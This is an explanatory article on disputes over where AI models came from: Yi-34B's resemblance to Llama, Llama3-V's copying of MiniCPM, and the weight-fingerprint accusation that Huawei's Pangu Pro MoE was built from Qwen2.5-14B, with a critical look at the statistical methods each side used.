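# The Huawei Pangu dispute and earlier rows over where AI models came from

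## What one model can take from another: Yi-34B and Llama3-V

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI said that the Chinese company Huawei had built its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei says it trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch, starting with random numbers rather than anyone else's model. There had already been two well-known disputes over where a model came from. In November 2023 a developer pointed out that Yi-34B, by the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had the same design as Meta's LLaMA with two internal names changed. In June 2024 two Stanford students withdrew Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text, after users found that it closely matched a model from Tsinghua University and the start-up ModelBest. People accused both teams of copying, but the evidence was very different in the two cases.

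A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its architecture specifies what kinds of layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in those layers. Yi-34B has 34 billion of them. Developers store weights in named blocks called tensors. The weights are random before training, which runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the predictions. The model's abilities come from the resulting values. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, under a licence the developers choose.

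### What there is to take

Researchers publish most architectures in papers. A developer who borrows one gets the model's design but not its trained weights, and a model with random weights produces gibberish until someone pays to train it.

Copying a model's program code gives a developer a little more than copying its plan, because it saves engineering work. A model comes with files that define its architecture in code, a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. Code also usually has a named author and a licence, so a developer can break a rule by copying it even when the gain is small.

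A developer's training budget pays for the model's weights. Taking another model's weights and training them further is called derivation, and its most common form is fine-tuning. Someone who does this gets nearly everything the first developer paid for at a small part of the cost.

A developer can also take a model's outputs by asking it questions and training a second model on the answers, which is called distillation. The developer copies no weights, and the second model may have a different architecture, but it picks up some of the first one's abilities and habits.

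Researchers who build tests for model origins differ in how clearly they separate these. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) treats altered weights and distillation as separate kinds of infringement, with a separate test for each, and mentions Llama3-V as a dispute over altered weights. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is less careful. It criticizes developers who claim to have trained their own models but "actually wrapped or fine-tuned" someone else's, and cites 01.AI next to OpenBMB, the group behind the model that Llama3-V resembled. That description roughly fits the OpenBMB case, but there is no good evidence that it fits Yi-34B.

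### Yi-34B: a borrowed design

01.AI, investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, released Yi-34B on 2 November 2023, according to its GitHub readme, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*. The company had trained the model on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in several languages, mainly for use in English and Chinese. The readme ranks Yi-34B first among open models that month on several benchmarks. Many people therefore wanted to use it, which led to the dispute.

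Developer Eric Hartford (ehartford) opened a discussion on Yi's page on Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models appear. He thanked the team for an excellent model, then wrote that Yi used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". He asked 01.AI to change the names back because programmers had written a lot of software for Llama models that finds each tensor by its name. He expected others to republish Yi with the Llama names if 01.AI didn't.

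The two tensors belong to a minor part of the model. Each Llama layer rescales the numbers passing through it twice, once before the attention step, in which the model relates each word to earlier ones, and once after it. The weights for these rescalings are named input_layernorm and post_attention_layernorm in Llama; 01.AI had named them ln1 and ln2. One person in the discussion linked to a change in ExLlamaV2, a program for running models, that changes the two names whenever the configuration file identifies a Yi model. Another read that change and 01.AI's code and found no other difference in the architecture, but said he might be overlooking something. Yi's tokenizer was new, with a vocabulary twice the size of Llama's.

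Richard Lin, who signed himself as the Yi team's open source director, agreed with Hartford. He wrote that the team had renamed things in its code during experiments and "kinda dropped the ball and didn't switch them back" before release. He apologised, promised to restore the Llama names, and said Hartford could submit the change himself or leave it to 01.AI. Hartford thanked him, and another user told Lin not to be hard on himself over a minor thing.

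The press was harsher. According to one participant in the discussion, Chinese media were full of criticism that week, and many people believed that 01.AI had changed the names to avoid Meta's Llama 2 licence. Most of the thread then debated whether that licence covered Yi at all. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported that 01.AI first told Chinese outlets that Yi drew on the industry's leading public results and followed the proven structure of GPT. That is true of nearly every language model, and it leaves out Llama. A day after Lin's post, 01.AI gave a somewhat different reason for the renaming in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. It said it had wanted to "fully test" the Llama model and had not meant to mask the source.

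An oversight seems likelier than concealment, because 01.AI published the file that defines Yi's architecture, and all but two of the names in it matched Llama's. Users noticed within days. It is still fair to criticize 01.AI for being slow to mention Llama. The company now states in its readme that Yi has the same architecture as Llama but is not a derivative of it, because 01.AI did not use Llama's weights.

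The charge came back in a stronger form on 21 February 2024, when the *New York Times* wrote that 01.AI had "built on Meta's technology" and trained its system with new data to make it more powerful. A reader would take this to mean that 01.AI had started from Meta's trained model. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models of its own, answered that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. The group went through the features that set Llama 2 apart from the original Transformer, the 2017 design from which almost all language models descend, and found that Meta had invented none of them:

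- SwiGLU, a small change to the arithmetic inside each layer, came from Google Brain in 2020.
- Rotary position embeddings, which let a model keep track of how far apart two words are, came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology in 2021.
- Pre-norm, the reordering that puts the rescaling before each step, came from several groups, among them Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia.
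- Grouped-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run for many users, came from Google in 2023.

01.AI could therefore have built the same architecture without looking at Llama. Meta did not disclose what was in its training data or release its training software, so 01.AI had to produce its own versions of both. EleutherAI added that its own early releases had the same kind of naming mismatch.

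This shows that 01.AI did not obtain a secret by using Llama's design. It does not prove that 01.AI left Llama's weights alone, because on that point EleutherAI relies on 01.AI's own description of how it built its data and training systems. But nobody had offered any evidence that 01.AI did use the weights. The discussion had established only that the architectures matched, which is almost no evidence about the weights. Yi runs in Llama software after two names are changed, which shows that its tensors have the shapes the software expects, but random numbers in the same shapes would load just as well.

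Many developers have trained their own weights for the same architecture. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Six were trained from scratch in separate runs by various companies and non-profits, and the rest were fine-tunes of those six. All but one of the statistics tested reliably distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones. The exception placed CodeLlama further from its parent, Llama 2, than it placed two independently trained models from each other. The tests could separate the pairs because models can share an architecture without sharing weights. Hartford made a similar point to the South China Morning Post, saying that models may share an architecture while the data behind them is "completely different".

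### Llama3-V: a model that made the same mistakes

On 29 May 2024, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, computer science students at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery, a graduate of the University of Southern California, announced Llama3-V. They said it performed about as well as GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, and cost less than $500 to train. One announcement drew more than 300,000 views, according to the Global Times' *Stanford AI project team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese model* (2024). The model reached the top five of Hugging Face's trending list, according to ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024).

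Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which OpenBMB, a joint open-source project of ModelBest and a Tsinghua laboratory, had released earlier that month. MiniCPM was itself built on two other models, according to OpenBMB's description, which cuuupid reposted in *MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5*. SigLip-400M turns images into numbers, and Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct handles the language. Nobody minded that, since OpenBMB said so openly. But it complicates the evidence, because a second team that started honestly from Llama 3 would also have ended up with something rather like MiniCPM on the language side.

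A Hugging Face user called pzc163 posted a complaint on MiniCPM's page accusing the Llama3-V project of "stealing a lot of academic work", and a similar complaint appeared as issue 196 on MiniCPM's GitHub page. *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, a blog summary by Java Tech Enthusiast that links to this issue, gives the fullest account of the findings. The files defining the two models matched line by line apart from variable names, and the configuration files had the same structure, with small changes to a few settings. TechNode reported that the tokenizers also matched, including the special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined for its model. Llama3-V's developers replied at first that their work came before MiniCPM's and that they had reused only a tokenizer from an older MiniCPM release. But that release's tokenizer files differ in size and content from the ones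 in Llama3-V, which corresponded to version 2.5, so Llama3-V can hardly be older than that version.

The accusers also swapped parts between the two models. Llama3-V's weights ran on MiniCPM's code without modification, and MiniCPM's weights ran on Llama3-V's code once someone had renamed the variables. The same experiment had worked with Yi in Llama software six months before. It proves that the architectures are identical and, together with the line-by-line match, that somebody copied code. It does not show whether anyone copied the weights, though people treated the result as damning.

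The evidence about the weights came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts written in ink on bamboo strips during the Warring States period (475–221 BC) and donated to Tsinghua University in 2008. *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* (Zhu and Zhao, 2024) cites ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, as saying that the company's team had spent months scanning the slips character by character and labelling each one by hand. The team then trained MiniCPM on this data, which it had not released. Llama3-V could also read the slips, and TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, as saying that "even the error examples are the same".

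Java Tech Enthusiast reports that the two models gave the same answer on 87% of 1,000 images of characters from the slips, far more often than any other pair of models in the comparison. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, and 182 of these errors overlapped.

The shared errors are the main evidence here. Two models that both read a character correctly may agree only because the reading is correct. Each could have learned it separately, and another team could in principle have made its own scans of the slips. A shared mistake has no such common cause. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) makes this point about a single model questioned in several languages, arguing that consistent wrong answers reveal more than consistent right ones because the model is less likely to have learned the same false information separately in each language.

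If the two models had made their mistakes independently, they would both have missed the same image about 46 times in 1,000 (0.236 × 0.194 × 1,000). They did so 182 times. This comparison slightly overstates the accusers' case, since a smudged character is hard for every model and unrelated models will miss many of the same images. Identical wrong readings are stronger evidence. At least one model was wrong on 248 images, so both were right on 752. An 87% match means 870 identical answers, so the models chose the same wrong character on about 118 of the 182 images they both missed. (This assumes one right reading per image, and that "overlapping" means both models missed the image.) A script has many characters to choose from, so even allowing for look-alikes, chance is an unlikely explanation for 118 matches.

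Shared errors can be weaker evidence of copying than these. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined questions from GPQA, a public multiple-choice science test, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both got wrong. On a small sample, it found signs that they tended to pick the same wrong option. That does not suggest that one company copied the other's weights. The models may have absorbed the same misconceptions from similar training text, and a multiple-choice test offers few wrong answers to choose from. The official answer may also sometimes be wrong. On one question, all four models rejected it and chose the same alternative. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that two independent models can produce very similar outputs if their developers trained them on similar data for the same specialised task. Most of these explanations do not apply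 to the slips Llama3-V shared with MiniCPM. The labelled data that produced them in MiniCPM was private, so Llama3-V's developers could not have trained on it and had no innocent way to get the same mistakes. Java Tech Enthusiast mentions that both models also failed in the same ways at "WebAgent" tasks, a feature internal to MiniCPM.

Outsiders could not repeat the test, because only ModelBest, the injured party, held the data. Matching errors also show that one model depends on the other, but not how. Distillation could in principle produce the same errors if someone had shown MiniCPM pictures of the slips and trained a second model on its replies, though that would have been a lot of work for a project with a $500 budget.

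A direct comparison of the weights addresses the second reservation. IT Services Circle reports in *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* that the differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred almost exactly on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Adding a little random noise to each of MiniCPM's weights would produce this pattern. When the accusers tried this, according to Java Tech Enthusiast, the resulting model behaved almost indistinguishably from Llama3-V.

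The bell curve is weaker evidence than it looks because both models were built on Llama 3. If two teams had fine-tuned Llama 3 separately, their weights would also differ by small amounts scattered around zero. Huang and colleagues found that, for this reason, a shared language model can make existing tests identify two separate image-reading models as one. The most useful figure would be for the connector, the part that passes information from the image side to the language side, because neither Llama 3 nor SigLip supplies it. IT Services Circle gives only a single number for the whole model. Still, the noise experiment and the slips together make any explanation other than copied weights unlikely.

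Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reported that the team conceded within days, on Sunday 2 June, that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. The model disappeared from Hugging Face. The first explanation, according to Yicai, was that it had problems running and needed repair. On Monday Garg and Sharma apologised on X and said they had taken down all references to Llama3-V. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) quoted Garg as writing, "It was our duty to verify our work against past research".

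They also said that Aljadery had written the code, that they had only helped promote the model on Medium and Twitter, and that they had not known of OpenBMB's work. After the accusations appeared, they said, they asked Aljadery for the training code and proof of originality but got no reply. Aljadery did not give reporters a version of events, so the only evidence for this division of labour is Garg and Sharma's word. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, replied to Garg, "How not to own your mistakes!" Garg and Sharma had admitted a failure to check, though headlines called it an admission of plagiarism. Neither of them said where Llama3-V's weights had come from, and by their own account they had never seen the code that had supposedly trained it.

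## The claim that Pangu Pro MoE was built from Qwen2.5-14B

HonestAGI based its case against Huawei almost entirely on statistics computed from model weights, whereas the case against Llama3-V relied largely on how the model behaved. Anyone could download the Pangu weights once Huawei had released the model.

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025 on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, along with software for running the model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. Huawei's Pangu Team had already described the model in a technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). It is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The team wrote that it had pre-trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, using about 4,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

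On 2 July Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) submitted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* to the preprint server arXiv, with a comment accusing Huawei's technical report of possible plagiarism, copyright violation and fabrication. Most news outlets date the accusation to 4 July, when HonestAGI posted the paper on GitHub. Huawei's AI laboratory, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on Saturday 5 July (see also Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Tech Edition (2025) dates both the posting and the reply a day later. Early on 6 July an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu published a long account of copying inside the lab. By 7 July HonestAGI's GitHub repository was gone (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*). A surviving copy opens with a note that the original "inexplicably disappeared", and nobody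 has said publicly who removed it.

The paper lists six authors and describes them as members of the "Honest AGI community". Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* that it could not contact the group or find out who was in it. The group's identity matters less here because both models are public and anyone can repeat the measurements, whereas the test with the bamboo slips depended on ModelBest's word.

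### What HonestAGI measured

HonestAGI alleges that Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its 14 billion weights for every token. Each layer consists mainly of an attention step followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. To upcycle such a model, a developer typically keeps the attention weights, replaces each feed-forward network with many networks, called experts, made from copies or pieces of it, adds a small router to choose among them, and trains the result on more text. This can expand a model from 14 billion weights to 72 billion.

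Yoon and colleagues looked at attention first because this process changes it least. A layer's attention has four large matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, the value matrix determines what information comes from it, and the output matrix feeds the result back into the rest of the model.

They took one kind of matrix at a time, say the query matrices, and computed the standard deviation of all the numbers in each layer's matrix. This measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. For the matrix W(l) in layer l:

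σ(l) = std(W(l))

This gives one number per layer, and the numbers for all the layers form a curve. Next they normalised the curve, so that they could compare models whose weights are larger or smaller overall. The standard way to do this is to subtract the curve's mean, m, and divide by the curve's own standard deviation, s:

a(l) = (σ(l) − m) / s

If b(l) is the same curve for a second model, and both have L layers, the correlation between the two is:

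r = (a(1)b(1) + a(2)b(2) + … + a(L)b(L)) / L

The result is 1 when the two curves have exactly the same shape, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the other upside down.

Suppose a model with three layers has query matrices with standard deviations of 0.020, 0.022 and 0.027, and another has 0.040, 0.044 and 0.054. The second set is twice the first, so the normalised curves are identical and r is 1, even though the two models need not have a single weight in common. The method compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer.

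The fingerprint also discards a lot of information. It reduces the four kinds of attention matrix across all 48 layers of Pangu Pro MoE to 192 numbers. Based on the dimensions in Huawei's technical report, those matrices contain about 3 billion weights, with about 26 million in each query matrix.

For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations for the four kinds of matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues ran the same comparison on twelve models from various developers, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs of Qwen models scored between 0.4 and 0.9, so the highest was not far below the Pangu figure. Yoon's team attributes that range to ordinary variation among models that share training methods and infrastructure. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, which is too few to show how often a rare coincidence happens. Whether 0.927 proves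 derivation depends on how high independently trained models can score, which other people later tested.

### Checks on known derivatives, and later additions

Yoon and colleagues tried the method on models whose origins are public. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the curves for the two models are almost indistinguishable. Two reasoning models that other developers fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B also kept its curves. The closest parallel to the Pangu charge is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling the dense model Qwen-1.8B. Its attention curves still closely resembled those of Qwen-1.8B.

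A derived model keeps its parent's curves at least for a while. But fine-tuning uses very little text compared with the 13 trillion tokens in Huawei's report, and a model might change a great deal over that much training. Yoon and colleagues present Pangu itself as proof that the fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens. This is circular, because Pangu is proof only if it came from Qwen, which is what they were trying to show.

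They then compared the feed-forward networks, each of which has three matrices, called gate, up and down. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had very similar curves for all three. On its face this is more surprising than the attention result, because each layer of Qwen2.5-14B has a single feed-forward network, while each layer of Pangu has 64 small experts and four shared ones. For contrast, they found that the curves of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, a mixture-of-experts model, differ substantially even though Alibaba made both. Yoon and colleagues call the probability that the Pangu match arose independently "extremely low", but one contrasting pair is weak evidence for such an estimate.

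Pangu Pro MoE has a different tokenizer from Qwen2.5-14B, with a vocabulary of 153,376 tokens. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei may have given random starting values to the tokens that Qwen lacked and then continued training. That is technically possible, but they had no evidence that Huawei did it.

After posting the paper, HonestAGI added comparisons at the suggestion of other developers. They survive in sweetsky123's copy of *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. The most interesting concerns biases, which are extra numbers that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. Pangu Pro MoE has biases for its queries, keys and values, as did Qwen models up to version 2.5. Most other open models no longer had them, and neither did Qwen3. Huawei could have copied this part of the architecture without using Qwen's weights. But the values of the biases also follow nearly the same curve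 in both models, with a spike in the early layers, and this is evidence about the weights. It would be stronger if HonestAGI had shown that an unrelated model with the same kind of biases lacks the spike.

HonestAGI found a similar match in the normalisation weights, which control the rescaling steps that 01.AI had renamed in Yi. Two of Alibaba's own mixture-of-experts models did not follow the same trend. The group also ran text from the Pile, a public collection, through the models and measured the size of the signals passing between layers. Pangu again resembled Qwen, although HonestAGI noted that signals grow from layer to layer in most models of this general design.

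The group admitted that one or two such overlaps could be coincidences, and that some other models overlap in their value and output matrices, but argued that Pangu had too many for coincidence. This argument is persuasive only to the extent that the overlaps are independent. If something in how the two companies trained their models shapes all of these curves at once, the matches are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

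Some critics also said that the method finds correlations between unrelated models, and others said that the paper cites studies that do not exist, according to the news site dev.ua. Invented references are a good reason to doubt that a paper was prepared carefully, and to recompute its figures before relying on them.

### Huawei's reply

Noah's Ark Lab responded in a WeChat post, which Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) described as an unusual step for a secretive lab. Only one point in the post directly addresses the charge. In the English version in BiaNews' *Suspected of "plagiarizing" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Huawei Pangu team responds officially* (2025), the lab said that it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend hardware and that the model was "not based on incremental training of models from other vendors". If this is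 true, HonestAGI is wrong, but the lab gave no evidence for it, and zhangxinyue and the other reporters who covered the post mention no reply to the correlations.

Huawei's wording is also narrower than it may look, because it rules out only other companies' models. It would still be true if Huawei had upcycled the model from a smaller one of its own. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports a broader claim, that Huawei trained the model from scratch.

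Huawei also said that Pangu Pro MoE was the first large model built entirely on Ascend chips. The claim was important to Huawei, which wants to show that developers can do without Nvidia's chips while American export controls restrict China's supply. But the claim has no bearing on where the weights came from, because a developer can load Qwen's weights onto Ascend chips and continue training them there.

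The lab then pointed to its architecture, the "mixture of grouped experts". Developers spread a model's experts over several chips, and in an ordinary mixture of experts the router picks the experts with the highest scores, whichever chips they are on. Some chips therefore get more work than others, and the less busy ones have to wait. The Pangu Team simulated this with 64 experts on eight chips and a batch of 16 tokens, and found some imbalance nearly every time. In Pangu Pro MoE, the 64 experts form eight groups of eight, normally with one group to a chip. The router picks exactly one expert from each group, so every chip runs the same number of experts.

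Pangu Pro MoE's grouped experts are a real design difference from Qwen2.5-14B, which has no experts. But they sit in the feed-forward part of each layer, and Huawei could have built them around attention weights copied from Qwen. Anyone who upcycles a dense model has to add a router and experts of some kind, so their presence doesn't count against upcycling.

Critics also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's files, according to zhangxinyue. The lab replied that some basic components used open-source code from other language models, that it had followed the licences, and that it had "clearly marked copyright declarations" in the files, as Zhang quotes it. Reuters noted that the lab did not name the models it had drawn on. The reply is a reasonable explanation of the copyright line, because developers who reuse licensed code are supposed to leave such notices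 in place, and someone trying to hide a copy would have had good reason to delete this one. The line shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei does not deny, but not whether it copied the weights.

Alibaba does not appear to have taken a public position on the claim. It did not immediately respond to Reuters and had still not commented when zhangxinyue wrote on 7 July. In the earlier Llama3-V dispute, by contrast, ModelBest supplied the best evidence against Llama3-V.

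### The anonymous account from inside Huawei

The account that appeared on 6 July is titled *盘古之殇*, roughly "The Tragedy of Pangu", but is better known in English as the "True Story of Pangu", after its GitHub repository. The writer claimed to work at Noah's Ark Lab and tried to prove it by listing managers, internal code names and details of working weekends in Suzhou. The writer showed no internal records, citing a fear of being traced by Huawei's information security staff, and said that parts of the story came from colleagues. Nobody appears to have verified the writer's identity or the story, so the claims that follow are allegations.

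According to the writer, a group in the lab that specialised in small models had repeatedly passed off other companies' models as its own. It first took Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, added layers and widened the feed-forward networks until the model had about 135 billion parameters, and presented it as an improved version of an older Pangu model, even though the older model had 107 layers and the new one had 82. The new model's code also still used Qwen's class names. The group then made Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, while telling colleagues that it had expanded a 7-billion-parameter model of its own. The writer pointed out that even this account would contradict the technical report. The writer alleged that the group later built a 718-billion-parameter model on top of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

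The writer did not accuse everyone at the lab, and swore on their life and honour that other colleagues had trained a different 135-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra, from scratch on Ascend chips. If that is right, Huawei knew how to train a large model on its own hardware, and the motive for copying was competition between teams.

HonestAGI had accused Huawei of false claims about how much it invested in training, but the writer disagreed. The writer said that the group kept training Pangu Pro MoE for so long to remove traces of Qwen that it used more than enough computing power to train a comparable model from scratch. Colleagues had also told the writer that the group deliberately trained on bad data for the same purpose. The writer was surprised that HonestAGI could still detect a resemblance, and conceded that HonestAGI's analysis was perhaps not strong enough.

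The account does not independently confirm HonestAGI's paper, because its writer had followed the dispute before publishing. HonestAGI said that several people claiming to be on the Pangu team had sent it messages supporting the charge, but that it could not verify them. Some of these people may have been the same person.

Huawei should have records that would test all of this. Companies that train large models save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. If Pangu Pro MoE started from random weights, its first checkpoints would be close to random, and the curves that HonestAGI measured would form only as training went on. If it started from Qwen2.5-14B, its first checkpoints would already show Qwen's curves. The anonymous writer complained that Huawei made its staff document every model's origins in tedious detail, but added that the small-model group never seemed to have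 to. Huawei does not appear to have published any early checkpoints or training logs, or a formal answer to HonestAGI's individual measurements.

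## How far a comparison of weights can settle the question

HonestAGI measured a similarity of 0.927 between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B. To get from that number to the claim that Huawei built one model from the other, Yoon and colleagues need all of the following to be true:

1. Models that different teams trained separately score well below 0.927.
2. Two separate teams would not reach 0.927 just by choosing the same depth, a similar design or a similar way of training.
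3. A model upcycled from Qwen2.5-14B would still score about 0.927 after training on 13 trillion tokens.

None of these is obviously false, but HonestAGI's evidence for each is thinner than it looks.

### Is 0.927 unusually high?

HonestAGI's comparison group was small, and most of it came from one company. In describing their experiments, Yoon and colleagues list fourteen models, including nine from Alibaba and a fine-tune of Meta's Llama. Apart from Pangu, the models come from only three independent sources: Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, which made OLMoE.

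The models also differ in depth, from 16 layers in OLMoE to 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. Yoon and colleagues compared models of different depths by stretching the shorter curve to the length of the longer one, which can misalign bumps that the two curves share. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 layers, so their curves needed no stretching. Unrelated models with 48 layers each would be a fairer comparison group.

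Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran HonestAGI's method on 27 pairs of models that seven developers had trained separately. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, the top of the range that HonestAGI reported for most pairs, and five scored above Pangu's 0.927. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B reached 0.956. If these figures are right, a score as high as Pangu's is not unusual for models trained separately.

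They may not be right. Chen and colleagues also propose a score called Trace. For each layer's matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and then they correlate the resulting curves. When the weights average close to zero, as they usually do, this quantity is nearly the standard deviation times a constant, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. Trace and HonestAGI's method should therefore agree almost exactly on the attention matrices, although Trace also averages in the three feed-forward matrices.

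Yet for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues report 0.93 by HonestAGI's method and 0.23 by Trace. Both scores can be right only if the two models' feed-forward curves have an average correlation of about −0.7, which would be strange. Perhaps Chen and colleagues did not calculate HonestAGI's score the way HonestAGI did. No unrelated pair scored above 0.63 on Trace, which is close to what HonestAGI found. So 0.927 may be unusual after all, but it is hard to be confident while two nearly identical calculations give such different results.

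### Why separate models might still match

A correlation over 48 layers provides far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. A straight line and a parabola that both rise from zero over 48 layers have a correlation of 0.97, so two models can score very high just because their weights spread out more with depth. Yoon and colleagues also calculated p-values, the probability of a correlation this high arising by chance, but the usual formula treats every layer as a separate observation. Their own method of stretching curves assumes that the curves are smooth, which means that neighbouring layers have similar values.

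Separate teams could get similar curves for ordinary reasons. Early layers do different work from late ones in nearly every language model, and developers copy each other's training settings, which affect how large the weights become. According to TMTPost, commenters on Chinese forums such as Zhihu argued that the standard deviation of the weights was not enough to show that two models were similar. HonestAGI admitted that some other models overlap in their value and output matrices. That is a problem for the comparison because Pangu matched Qwen best on those two kinds of matrix.

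HonestAGI has a partial answer to the objection about training settings. Alibaba's models share much of their training methods, yet some scored only 0.4 when compared with one another. If shared methods were enough to produce a match, those scores should have been higher. But most of those models also differ in depth, which could explain the low scores.

It is also unclear what score a heavily retrained copy should get. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models fine-tuned or otherwise adapted from a known parent, and all scored at least 0.997 by HonestAGI's method, well above Pangu. Training on 13 trillion tokens would presumably lower the score, but Yoon and colleagues had no independent case to show by how much.

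### Matching the channels one by one

Most of these objections arise because HonestAGI reduces a matrix of millions of weights to one number. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) uses a stricter test, MDIR, that keeps much more of the information. Ruichong Zhang is at Tsinghua University, and Daniel Goldstein is at EleutherAI and Recursal AI.

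A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the list has 5,120 positions, or channels. Which information each channel carries depends on the random numbers the model started with. Putting the channels in another order would not improve the model's predictions, so training is not expected to rearrange them. Two models with different random starts should therefore have unrelated channels, even if they learned from the same text, while a model built from another model's weights should keep that model's channels.

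MDIR starts with the tokens that appear in both vocabularies and finds the rotation that brings one model's embeddings as close as possible to the other's. This rotation is a square table, with a row for each channel of one model and a column for each channel of the other. Each entry is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two channels correspond. The program then pairs off the channels so that the sum of the paired entries, T, is as large as possible. With n channels, T cannot exceed n. The probability of reaching a given T by chance is roughly

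p ≈ n! × exp(−T²/2)

The exponential is the probability for one particular pairing. Multiplying by n!, the number of possible pairings, corrects for having picked the best one. With 896 channels, the formula gives a probability below 1 only when T exceeds about 102.

Pangu and Qwen have different tokenizers, so Zhang and Goldstein checked whether the test still works after a tokenizer change. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels, replaced its embeddings with new ones set to zero, and trained it on 12 billion tokens with a different tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens, T was 94.5, too low to mean anything. After 3.3 billion it was 179.6, which gives a probability of about 10^−4750, and the program had paired 828 of the 896 channels correctly. By 4.8 billion tokens it had paired all of them. During training, the new embeddings had taken on the channel arrangement of the rest of the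 network.

A second experiment tested whether shared training data could produce a match. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched clearly, but those with different starting weights showed no significant match, even when trained on the same data. Their attention matrices did show some similar block patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein think came from the shared data. This is a good reason to trust embeddings more than the attention matrices on which HonestAGI mainly relied.

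Zhang and Goldstein also compared several methods on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for telling derived models from unrelated ones. MDIR had an accuracy of 1.000, and HonestAGI's method, listed as PDF (parameter distribution fingerprint), had 0.996. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated models, HonestAGI's method caught 99.2% of the derived ones. But LeaFBench lacks some of the harder cases, such as models enlarged from smaller ones, so it is a poor guide to how the method does on a case like Pangu. Zhang and Goldstein therefore tried MDIR on 25 more models, including two that Alibaba had upcycled, and it identified every known relationship.

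The August 2025 version of their paper applies MDIR to Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B. The two models share 101,486 tokens, about two thirds of Pangu's vocabulary. T was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120, while the formula allows for values up to about 280 by chance. The resulting probability is about 10^−3,222,373. This figure is not literal, and the same version says the true probability is much larger, though still significant. The paper concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

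The February 2026 version is more cautious. It lists Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin", and Zhang and Goldstein add that they did not design the method to make direct accusations.

MDIR would also give a match if two models had started from the same random numbers, even if nobody had copied a trained model. This could happen by accident, since developers sometimes leave the setting that controls those numbers at its default. But it is very hard to believe that Huawei and Alibaba generated the same numbers in the same order for models with different vocabularies and feed-forward layers.

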